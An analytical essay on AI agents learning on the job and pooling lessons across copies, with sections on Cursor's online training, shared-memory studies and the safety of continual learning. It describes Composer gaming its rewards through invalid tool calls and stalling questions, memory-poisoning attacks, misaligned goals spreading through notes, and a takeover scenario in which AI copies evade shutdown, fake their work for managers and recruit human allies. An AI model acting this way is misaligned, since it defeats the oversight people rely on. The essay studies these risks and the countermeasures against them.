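In the essay's example, the AI at the top is "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai sees his company through filtered reports and a limited number of meetings. Mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel doesn't expect it to rely on plain averaging, and suggests it could also use written summaries, exchange the model's internal representations directly, or edit particular weights to insert a specific insight. A footnote considers an argument for staying with words, that fitting experience into a short message forces a mind to work out what matters.

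Patel calls the essay casual speculation and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also assumes AIs that can already do almost anything a person can, so it addresses how much more valuable copies would be once they can learn on the job. It gives no reason to think that copying would give them that ability.

In June 2025, Patel made the bolder claim that if copies of an AI spread through the economy, learned their jobs and combined what they learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might functionally become a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) quite rapidly, even without further improvement in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", to distinguish it from one in which AIs write the code for better AIs inside a laboratory.

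Such an AI would certainly have superhuman breadth. Nobody has worked as a bookkeeper, a surgeon and a patent lawyer, and an AI that had done all three might notice connections that no specialist would. It is less certain that the AI would also have superhuman depth. The pooled experience of a thousand ordinary bookkeepers would cover almost every unusual case in bookkeeping, but it wouldn't obviously lead to a better theory of accounting, let alone make the AI better at physics. Patel's claim holds only if copies keep improving past the level of experienced people, and the agents tested so far have mostly shown that they can learn a few lessons over a few dozen tasks.

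### Why the first developer may not run away with the lead

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still expected that within a decade or two there would be billions of minds that could copy and merge their learning, but he described a slower path to them. He had adopted a suggestion from AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do specialised jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. He compared progress on continual learning to progress on in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be very powerful, and developers have been improving it ever since.

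Patel accepts that if one developer suddenly solved continual learning completely, it would win outright, because its model would learn more as more people used it, and so attract more customers. But he expects that some developer will get a first version partly working, and that rivals will see how it works by using it, soon copy it and improve it slightly. He says that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as the user data that chatbot makers collect, have done very little to reduce competition. He suspects that staff moving between companies, rumours or reverse engineering cancel them out.

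This addresses the worry about a secret method better than the worry about data, because a rival that copies the method doesn't get the experience that the leader's agents have already collected. Patel replies that experience has diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a lot from deployment, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he wouldn't be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of instances.

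The returns depend on how rare the important situations are. Take a problem that one worker meets on average once in ten years, or with a chance of 1/120 in any month. The chance that at least one of n copies meets it in a given month is

1 − (119/120)ⁿ

If one worker would meet a problem about once in ten years, the chance that at least one copy meets it within a month is about 8% with ten copies and 99.98% with a thousand. For such problems, a developer with a thousand copies would gain almost nothing from having a million. If one worker would meet the problem only once in a thousand years, the chance is about 8% with a thousand copies and nearly 100% with a million. Missing such rare problems probably matters little in invoice processing. But in scientific research or computer security, one rare observation can be worth more than years of routine work, so a large fleet might keep its advantage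 for longer.

### A thousand copies in a hundred firms

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are spread evenly over 100 firms, and one worker needs four months to learn a particular skill. If copies learn at a human rate and their experience simply adds up, n copies that share everything need

t = T/n

where T is four months, or about 2,920 hours. A general skill, such as spotting a duplicate invoice, is useful in all 100 firms, so all 1,000 copies can contribute and t is about three hours. Local knowledge is useful only in one firm. The ten copies there need a tenth of four months, or about twelve days. Both figures are calendar time that includes nights and weekends. In working hours, the first would be about 40 minutes.

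Even at twelve days, the copies would learn much faster than any new employee, but few of the assumptions behind that figure are likely to hold. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | General skill, 1,000 copies | Local knowledge, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Experience adds up completely | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Copies' experience overlaps (ρ = 0.1) | 12 days | 23 days |
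| A quarter of the four months is unavoidable waiting | 31 days | 40 days |
| Copies learn a hundredth as much as a person from the same experience | 12 days | 3.3 years |

Overlap matters because copies that do similar work meet many of the same situations. Let ρ measure how far two copies' lessons coincide, from 0 for completely separate lessons to 1 for identical ones. A standard formula for combining correlated measurements then gives the number of copies with fully separate experience that would teach as much:

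n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 separate ones, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. The formula is only a rough guide to learning, but it implies that adding copies soon stops helping if they do the same work and can help a lot if their work is unfamiliar. Copies in one office probably learn more of the same things than copies in different industries do, which particularly limits how much extra copies can add to local knowledge.

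Some lessons take time however many copies there are. A supplier may take 30 days to dispute a payment, and the accounts close only once a month. If the copies have to see the result of one attempt before they can try something better, they must wait for each result in turn. Where a fraction f of the original four months is waiting of this kind, the total becomes

t = fT + (1 − f)T/n

When f is a quarter, the waiting alone takes a month, so a thousand copies can learn the general skill only nine days sooner than ten copies can learn the local one. For work such as running an election campaign, f is close to 1 and sharing hardly speeds up learning.

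The last row covers agents that learn inefficiently. Large numbers of agents can make up for this in general skills, since a thousand of them still finish in twelve days. Ten would need more than three years to learn one firm's habits, and many of those habits would have changed by then. The best agents now match or beat typical students at learning short text games within a context window, so a hundredfold handicap is probably too large for lessons of that kind, though it may be too small for methods that train the weights.

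Sharing also has a limited effect on an instance's value if copies stop improving at the level of an experienced worker. On the illustrative curve used earlier, 1,000 instances that never learn match about 444 employees who stay for two years. If ten copies in each firm pooled their experience perfectly, they would learn ten times as fast and average 0.99 of a veteran's output over the two years, compared with 0.90 for the employees. The 1,000 instances would then match about 1,100 employees, and instant learning would raise this only to about 1,110. Sharing can therefore make an instance worth slightly more than an employee instead of much less, but copies would have to learn more than any veteran knows to be valuable enough to support Patel's claim about superintelligence.

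### Lessons that conflict or turn out to be wrong

Suppose 60 of the 100 firms want exceptions on a separate sheet and 40 want them highlighted on the main one. A shared store can attach the firm's name to each rule. A merged model can learn both rules only if its context indicates which firm it is working for, both during training and afterwards. Otherwise, it will tend to follow the majority and use the wrong format for the other 40 firms. This is worse than not learning, because a newcomer who doesn't know the rule might ask which format the firm wants.

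Mistakes spread the same way as good lessons. If each of 1,000 copies saves one lesson a day and 1% of lessons are wrong, the shared store gains ten wrong lessons a day, and every copy can read all of them. An isolated agent would pick up one wrong lesson every hundred days on average. Sharing doesn't necessarily make things worse, because a correction also reaches every copy, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

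Sharing can make a mistake harder to notice. In the earlier example, one agent wrongly concludes that a supplier doesn't issue credit notes. If the other nine agents work separately, one of them will probably ask for a credit note and get it. If they read the first agent's lesson before they start, none of them will ask, and the mistake may go unnoticed. Clones have this problem even before they share any lessons, because they start with the same misunderstandings. Ten human clerks tend to make different mistakes and catch some of one another's.

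*Learning on the Job* describes several safeguards. An agent can't save a lesson in the middle of a conversation, when it may be confidently wrong. After a failure with no correction, it can record only what to avoid, because it has no evidence about what would have worked. Filters reject malicious or low-value lessons. Agents also rate the lessons they use, and their ratings affect how prominently those lessons appear in later searches.

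In the experiment, the memory showed little sign of disturbing existing abilities. Without memory, Mistral Large passed 13 of the 97 banking tasks at least once. It still passed 11 of those 13 after learning from verdicts and 10 after learning from corrections, and chance could explain these losses. But only one agent at a time wrote to each memory store, and a thousand agents recording half-understood lessons from unreliable customers would be a much harder test.

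### Reading another model's notes

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a lesson helps an agent that didn't write it. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had each built up a store of lessons while learning from corrections. The researchers froze both stores so that nothing could be added, and had each model attempt the 97 tasks again with the other's store.

| Model | Own success rate without memory | With the other model's store | Reported gain (95% interval) |
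|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.289 | 0.224 (0.160 to 0.289) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.066 (0.018 to 0.119) |

Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, even compared with its fourth attempts, when its own store was fullest. More surprisingly, Sonnet, the stronger model, also learned something from Mistral's notes. The two models could solve different tasks, so each store held something that the other model lacked.

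The two gains differ mostly because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, while Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet never solved. On those tasks, the writer had saved a lesson from its solution, but the reader still succeeded on only about 31% of attempts in both directions. The estimate for Sonnet as the reader is very uncertain because it rests on seven tasks. Assuming that copies absorb everything in a shared store would overstate the benefit about threefold in this setting.

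Because the tasks were repeated, the results show that a new agent can take over recurring cases from an old one, but not that pooled lessons help with cases no agent has handled before.

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that another model's notes can also do harm. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated open model, notes distilled from the work of the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 52.2% to 50.6%, which could easily be chance. It gained about one point on two other tests. Notes from its own work worked better, and raised its MATH500 score to 60.0%.

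Chang and colleagues think notes mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. A method that suits a strong model may be no use to a weak one that can't carry out the steps. They therefore have both models attempt the same problem, compare the attempts, and save only what separated success from failure, as a rule to follow and an error to avoid. This raised the small model's average over the four tests from 57.1% to 71.6%, and the large model's from 70.8% to 79.6%. The small model could get most of its gain without a second model, since comparing several of its own attempts brought it to 67.5%.

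The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The banking rules were mostly facts about one bank's procedures, which are equally true for any model, while how well advice on approaching a mathematics problem works depends more on which model follows it. If this explains the different results, facts about a workplace should transfer between models fairly well, and working methods less well. Copies with identical weights largely avoid this problem until the provider releases a new model, which has to work from its predecessor's notes. A company might want to check that the notes still help.

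### A coding model that retrains every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps training its Tab model after release, whereas the usual practice is to release a fixed model and replace it months later. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that each suggestion a user accepts or rejects becomes training data.

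In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when users will accept it at least a quarter of the time. The calculation behind each update is valid only for data from the current model, which means that Cursor has to release every new version to users before it can train the next. When Jain wrote, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

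The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 25 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a useful but narrow kind of experience.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. They collect billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test for anything that has got worse, and release the result. This is merging in the full sense, because one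 set of weights is trained on everybody's work and everybody gets the update.

The reported gains are modest. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error. Each update also draws on a large amount of experience. At the 200,000 tokens a day assumed earlier for the invoice agent, one billion tokens is 5,000 working days, or about 20 years of work. Jackson and colleagues explain that the updates need large batches because the signal is noisy. The updates come almost as fast as the three hours in the example, but each one uses decades of experience to make a small improvement.

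Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't changed the rewards.

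Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated environment, because people trying to get work done will complain. That seems fair for a coding assistant, whose users look at each answer and usually respond within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to come every few hours or less often, but to be clearer because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. If an agent's errors came to light only at the annual audit, a bad habit would spread through hundreds of updates before anyone complained.

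### What customers won't share

A firm may not want its experience in a store that other firms can search, or in weights that they use. Separate stores partly solve this, since one Spark server can hold several isolated stores, each with its own access rules. The ten copies at one firm can then share lessons that the other 990 can't access. A provider can also delete a departing customer's store, but it can't easily remove that customer's contribution from merged weights without going back to an earlier version and repeating the training without it.

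Removing private details is another option, but it can also remove the local knowledge that makes a lesson useful. The banking agents in *Learning on the Job* had instructions to save reusable patterns, "not one-off facts like names or account numbers". This makes sense for general lessons, but "Supplier A bills freight separately" is useless without the supplier's name. Leaving out names also doesn't always protect the firm, because a rule that a certain kind of supplier will give a 12% discount if pressed is worth money to every competitor.

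Patel's essay on automated firms gives companies another reason to refuse. If anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's remaining advantage is its knowledge of its industry and the data it holds. Patel notes that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it without stealing them. A company in that position would be unwise to let its AI provider train on its work and sell the result to rivals.

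Such refusals would do little harm to the learning of general skills. If only 30 of the 100 firms shared their agents' experience, 300 copies would still learn a general skill in about ten hours in the ideal case. Local knowledge doesn't need to be shared outside the firm. Refusals would do the most harm to the learning of industry-specific knowledge. Five competing insurers, with ten copies each, could learn the quirks of their trade five times as fast by pooling their experience as by working alone. If their agents learned a hundredth as much as people do, pooling would cut the time from more than three years to eight months. But these firms also have the strongest reasons to keep their experience from one another.

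### Good at everyone's job, new to this one

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* bases its objection to periodic retraining on the distinction between a model's "world model", its general understanding of how things work, and its "world state", its grasp of the particular situation it is in. Retraining on pooled sessions improves the world model, but the world state exists only in the keys and values cached for the current context, so it disappears when the session ends. People keep developing both throughout their lives, and can recall events in order, with more detail for the more important ones. The essay concludes that monthly retraining could produce very powerful coding agents that still couldn't fully automate a job.

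Cursor's experience fits this. A version of Composer released this afternoon may be slightly better at editing code than this morning's, but when it opens an old project, it still lacks the information to explain why one strange line has to stay. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations whose code differs from the norm. Training on a narrower group of users would address this problem, but the updates would use far less data, and the current method already needs billions of tokens to make progress.

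The objection is weaker against a provider that merges general skill into the weights and keeps local knowledge in a private store for each firm. The shared model would get better at judging what to write down and how to use it, while each store would hold the facts about its firm. Training models to take useful notes has already worked on a small scale, and nothing prevents a provider from doing it with experience from thousands of workplaces. For the company-specific skills that Patel stresses, the benefit of sharing depends on how many copies work at the same firm. A firm that runs a single instance gets no local knowledge from the other 999, so even an instance that learned as fast as a person would need the full four months.

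## What the limit does to counts of AI copies in a conflict with humans

Estimates that treat AI copies as workers also appear in arguments about whether AI could overpower humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people to win a conflict, because enough copies could rival humanity in numbers and resources. He leaves aside why AIs might attack and assumes they would coordinate against people.

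Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running, which gives

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work by one copy. That is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies working for a year each, roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

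He calls a system "human-level" if it can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. This assumes on-the-job learning, since a remote worker gets better over months. He also suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and employers pay such people partly for their experience.

### What equals one worker

Other forecasters have made similar counts. *Counting AGIs* reviews several, including those of Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many AIs OpenAI's chips could run in late 2025, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts how many a leading company could run by the end of 2027. The results differ enormously, partly because each count equates an AI with a person differently.

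| Estimate | Number | What equals one person |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About 300 million for a year | A human-level system running at 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Davidson | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 | 10 tokens a second |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps 100 million | 100 tokens a minute |
| Epoch AI | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | 240,000 tokens a day, or the tokens GPT-5 uses on a day's worth of METR's tasks |
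| AI 2027 | 1 million at 50 times human speed | 10 words a second |

Counting tokens or words leaves out what a worker knows about a particular job. *Counting AGIs* discusses some differences between AIs and people (AIs don't sleep, may be better motivated and work faster), but not differences in learning from experience.

Epoch's calculation from METR's tasks partly accounts for experience, because METR timed skilled people who were new to each task. The result is therefore equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million skilled newcomers. If maintainers generally worked 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as they did on METR's four issues, the same computing power would match only 0.13 to 4.8 million maintainers.

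A discount of this size only slightly weakens Karnofsky's argument. If 1,000 instances that never learn do the work of 444 employees, 317 million do the work of 141 million employees. The computing power he assumes each copy needs is a larger source of uncertainty. His figure is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he took it from, and using the central estimate while leaving the training run unchanged would cut his count to 32 million. Missing experience is a serious objection only if it would keep any number of copies from doing something essential.

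### Premises that depend on learning

The inability to learn on the job most weakens the premise that a human-level system exists. On one view, a system that can't learn on the job isn't human-level, so the argument doesn't apply yet. This fits how forecasters describe the systems they are counting. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects an agent that joins a company and is "onboarded like a new human hire".

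But this view only postpones the problem, and the delay could make it worse. *Counting AGIs* projects how much computing power the developer of the largest model will have each year. If each copy needs as much computing power as Karnofsky estimates, that developer could run about 1.1 million copies in 2026, 220 million in 2030 and 570 million in 2032. Patel gives even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032. If a solution came late, the first systems to use it could have far more copies from the start. The projections assume that companies keep finding the power and chips for larger clusters.

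Another view is that the argument already applies to work that needs little local knowledge. Epoch AI limits its estimate of 7 million digital workers in this way, by counting only the tasks that AI can already do. This seems the better way to think about a conflict, because an attacker doesn't need to do every job in the economy. Millions of copies that were excellent at breaking into computers could still do great harm even if they were hopeless at running an office. Whether they could defeat humanity depends on whether they could avoid the work they were bad at, or get people to do it for them.

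The premise about computing power still holds, but learning would use some of that power. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 operations per weight to process a token and about 6 to train on one. An agent that trained once on everything it processed would therefore need about 8 operations per weight for each token instead of 2, so chips that could run 317 million fixed copies could run only about 79 million learning copies. Learning would take less computing power if copies trained one shared set of weights on selected experience, or learned only through notes.

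Coordination also depends on memory. Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave well for a long time while they wait for an opportunity. An instance with no saved state can't carry a plan from one session to the next, or find out what earlier instances promised. Copies with identical weights might still act together without communicating, if each recognised the same opportunity and responded the same way. Agents can also share information without any change to their weights, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did during one evaluation in July 2026, according to METR. But a conspiracy lasting months would need records, which defenders might find.

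### The work a takeover would involve

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies have to find somewhere safe from shutdown, make money, recruit people, develop weapons and gain control of factories or military equipment. Some of these jobs require much more local experience than others.

Attacking software probably requires the least on-the-job learning. Karnofsky expects AIs to find security holes in the servers of the companies running them. An intruder can read code and settings directly, and general skill helps a lot. The defenders know which systems matter and what normal activity looks like, but this advantage shrinks as the intruder records what it finds and shares it with clones. It would be harder to keep up what Karnofsky calls "fakery", in which a company's AIs appear to be working on its products while they use its servers for something else. The AIs would have to know what managers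 check and keep their story consistent for months, so instances would need good notes.

Research inside a laboratory needs more experience, and extra copies may add little. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. If an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, the laboratory should run no copies and use the chips for experiments. Much of the skill in choosing experiments comes from seeing earlier ones fail. If one instance acquired good judgement and could save it, the laboratory could clone that instance, but the experiments would take as long as before.

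Weapons research raises a similar problem if it depends on new science. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on what would change if agents learned after release, quotes Steven Byrnes on open-ended learning, which means inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them. He believes language models can't do this at all. If they can, he expects them to need continual changes to their weights, because a context window couldn't hold centuries' worth of unfamiliar, interconnected ideas.

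If Byrnes is right, models with fixed weights couldn't invent technology far beyond human understanding. That would weaken the older argument, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligence would win by inventing overwhelming weapons. It would weaken Karnofsky's argument less, since AIs could still use dangerous technology that people already understand.

Some ways of making money, such as trading, rely largely on public data and give quick feedback, while others, such as running a manufacturer, depend on particular customers, suppliers and staff. Even in trading, millions of identical copies would often spot the same opportunities and compete the profits away. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers and hold property for the AIs. The AIs could also buy local knowledge from such allies, though every person they recruited might report them.

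Persuading a stranger in one conversation mostly takes general skill, but winning over a particular chief executive takes knowing whom he trusts and what he fears, which his colleagues have spent years learning. An AI with access to his messages could learn much of this in minutes, but not what he has said only in person. Keeping him as an ally is harder without memory. One offer Karnofsky imagines is a genuine promise that the AIs will treat their allies better once the AIs are in charge, but a promise means little if the next instance has no record of it. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that lasting memory allows commitments and deals, and sees this as potentially useful for keeping AI safe. Lasting memory would also make an AI's promises to human accomplices more believable.

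Human incumbents probably have their largest advantage in physical supply chains. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that people can copy software almost instantly, but workers have to build each robot from physical components in factories. Those workers know which machine overheats and which supplier delivers late. An AI could learn these things only as fast as the factory ran. Once it had learned to run one plant, its copies could take over similar plants more quickly, though each plant would have its own faults and suppliers.

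All these human advantages depend on people still doing the work. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies and governments will put AIs to work throughout the economy long before any conflict, because it is profitable. Agents that can't learn their jobs would get fewer positions of responsibility, which makes this scenario less likely. But if agents kept good records for years while experienced staff retired, the AIs would have more local knowledge than the people.

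Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs. In that world, a single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. Its copies would have general skills but no experience of any particular workplace, so people's local knowledge would give them the greatest advantage in this scenario.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

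If developers solved on-the-job learning, AI copies would become more useful in a conflict, and some current safety methods would work less well. Providers now test a model and then release it unchanged. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) shows how this approach could fail, using an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as people use it. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Users later object to some refusals, often because they are security professionals with a good reason to ask. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects. The original test result would then no longer describe it, even though nobody had attacked it.

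Testing more often would help, although the model might also learn from the tests and behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembled one. It is also unclear how often would be enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which an agent's behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. If each invoice counted as one interaction, an agent that handled 100 invoices a day would reach that number in ten working days. The survey describes the figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real experience may vary much more or much less than simulated experience.

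In the slides for the CoLLAS (2025) keynote, Chan argues that the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models behave as intended is too expensive to repeat continually. That would be a serious problem in one of Chan's scenarios, where every Fortune 500 company has its own model that keeps learning about its business.

Cursor's experience is more encouraging, since Jackson and colleagues test every new version of Composer before release. But they test for regressions, which are easier to define than a change in a model's goals, and they relied on monitoring to catch Composer's habit of putting off risky edits.

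Learning after release could also undo some of a developer's precautions. For example, developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but an agent that learns on the job could pick it up later. A malicious user could present the material in small pieces that each look harmless to a filter.

### Errors and goals that last

Lasting memory can make an agent less safe even if its weights never change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model, work through three rounds of software tasks and summarise useful strategies. Adding these summaries to the agent's context cut its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison was with an empty memory, so some of this change might come from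 adding any long text about completing coding tasks.

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave models invented work histories in which a bad habit had earned good feedback. One history led a medical agent to offer only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful pattern in over 60% of cases. The test shows that past success can lead a model to ignore what its user needs, but not how often this would happen at work, because the researchers wrote the 40 cases to tempt the models.

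Training the weights caused similar problems. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in every model they tested that had trained on tasks it generated itself. A computer-use agent that chose its own practice tasks stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Outsiders can also exploit an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks that create a lasting memory through a single tool call or an ordinary-looking web page, and others that plant instructions that stay dormant until a later session. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a stored remark can become "silently authoritative" when an agent later retrieves it as established knowledge. A model in a plain chat session could make the same mistake, but it would not carry over to later sessions.

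The idea that an agent might acquire a lasting goal is more speculative. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares agents with people whose jobs change their priorities, such as professionals who become less honest about their time because employers reward billable hours. An agent might also reflect on conflicting instructions and form a new view of what it should be trying to do. With lasting memory, it could save that view and act on it for months.

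In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen describes how an unusual goal could spread through shared memory. Suppose one instance objects to how its developer treats AIs and leaves a note urging later instances to do something about it. If each note leads R later instances, on average, to write similar ones, the notes die out when R is below 1 and multiply when it is above 1. At 0.5, the original note leads to one more in total (0.5 + 0.25 + …). At 2, the tenth round contains 1,024 notes.

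Mallen argues that goals about long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an instance with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. Tests before release could easily miss a goal that appeared in one session out of many thousands. He also says that nobody has yet seen a clear example of goals spreading this way, and that it is uncertain what kind of memory they would spread through.

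Shared weight updates could spread an unwanted habit without any instance intending it, and they are harder to reverse selectively than changes to an agent's files. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from those files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### Inspecting and resetting memory

Readable notes could make some agents easier to supervise than models are now. After six months, the invoice agent that saves one 500-token lesson a day has a file of about 47,000 words, which a person could read in a little over three hours. The file would show an auditor what the agent had learned about every supplier, which is much harder to find out from the model's weights. With millions of separate files, people would need other models to do most of the reading.

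Redwood Research recommends other precautions that are possible because the original model was mostly well behaved. A developer can reset an agent to its tested state, delete memories regularly, keep several separate memory stores, or use a copy without memory to monitor one that has it. In the example of spreading notes, each of these should lower R. But deleting memories throws away useful experience, and a monitor without the history may not recognise a harmful action.

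Learning could also help developers correct an agent's behaviour. If an agent handled a new situation badly, they could retrain it straight away instead of adding another rule to its instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a learning model a little character training, which reinforces the traits and values its developer wants, before each daily release. Trajectory's founders told Inc. Russia that compulsory human control over retraining makes their service much safer than unsupervised self-improvement. This control is less effective if people can't tell what each update has changed.

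These considerations favour text over weight updates where text is good enough. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends research that would make text-based learning more competitive, and *RADE* (2026) also argues that developers shouldn't meet every demand for learning by changing the weights. But readable memory can still be unsafe. Written strategies alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, and an auditor can miss a note's hidden meaning. Text is also easy to copy. If everything that makes an agent distinctive is in a few files, another agent could reproduce that agent without stealing weights, by loading the files into a model it already has access to.

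Developers may also use different kinds of learning inside and outside the company. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says they are somewhat unlikely to sell agents whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can read. It says they may use such agents internally for difficult research and sell fixed snapshots that they have tested for safety. The agents that keep changing would then run in the developer's data centres, where Karnofsky places the first several hundred million copies in his calculation.
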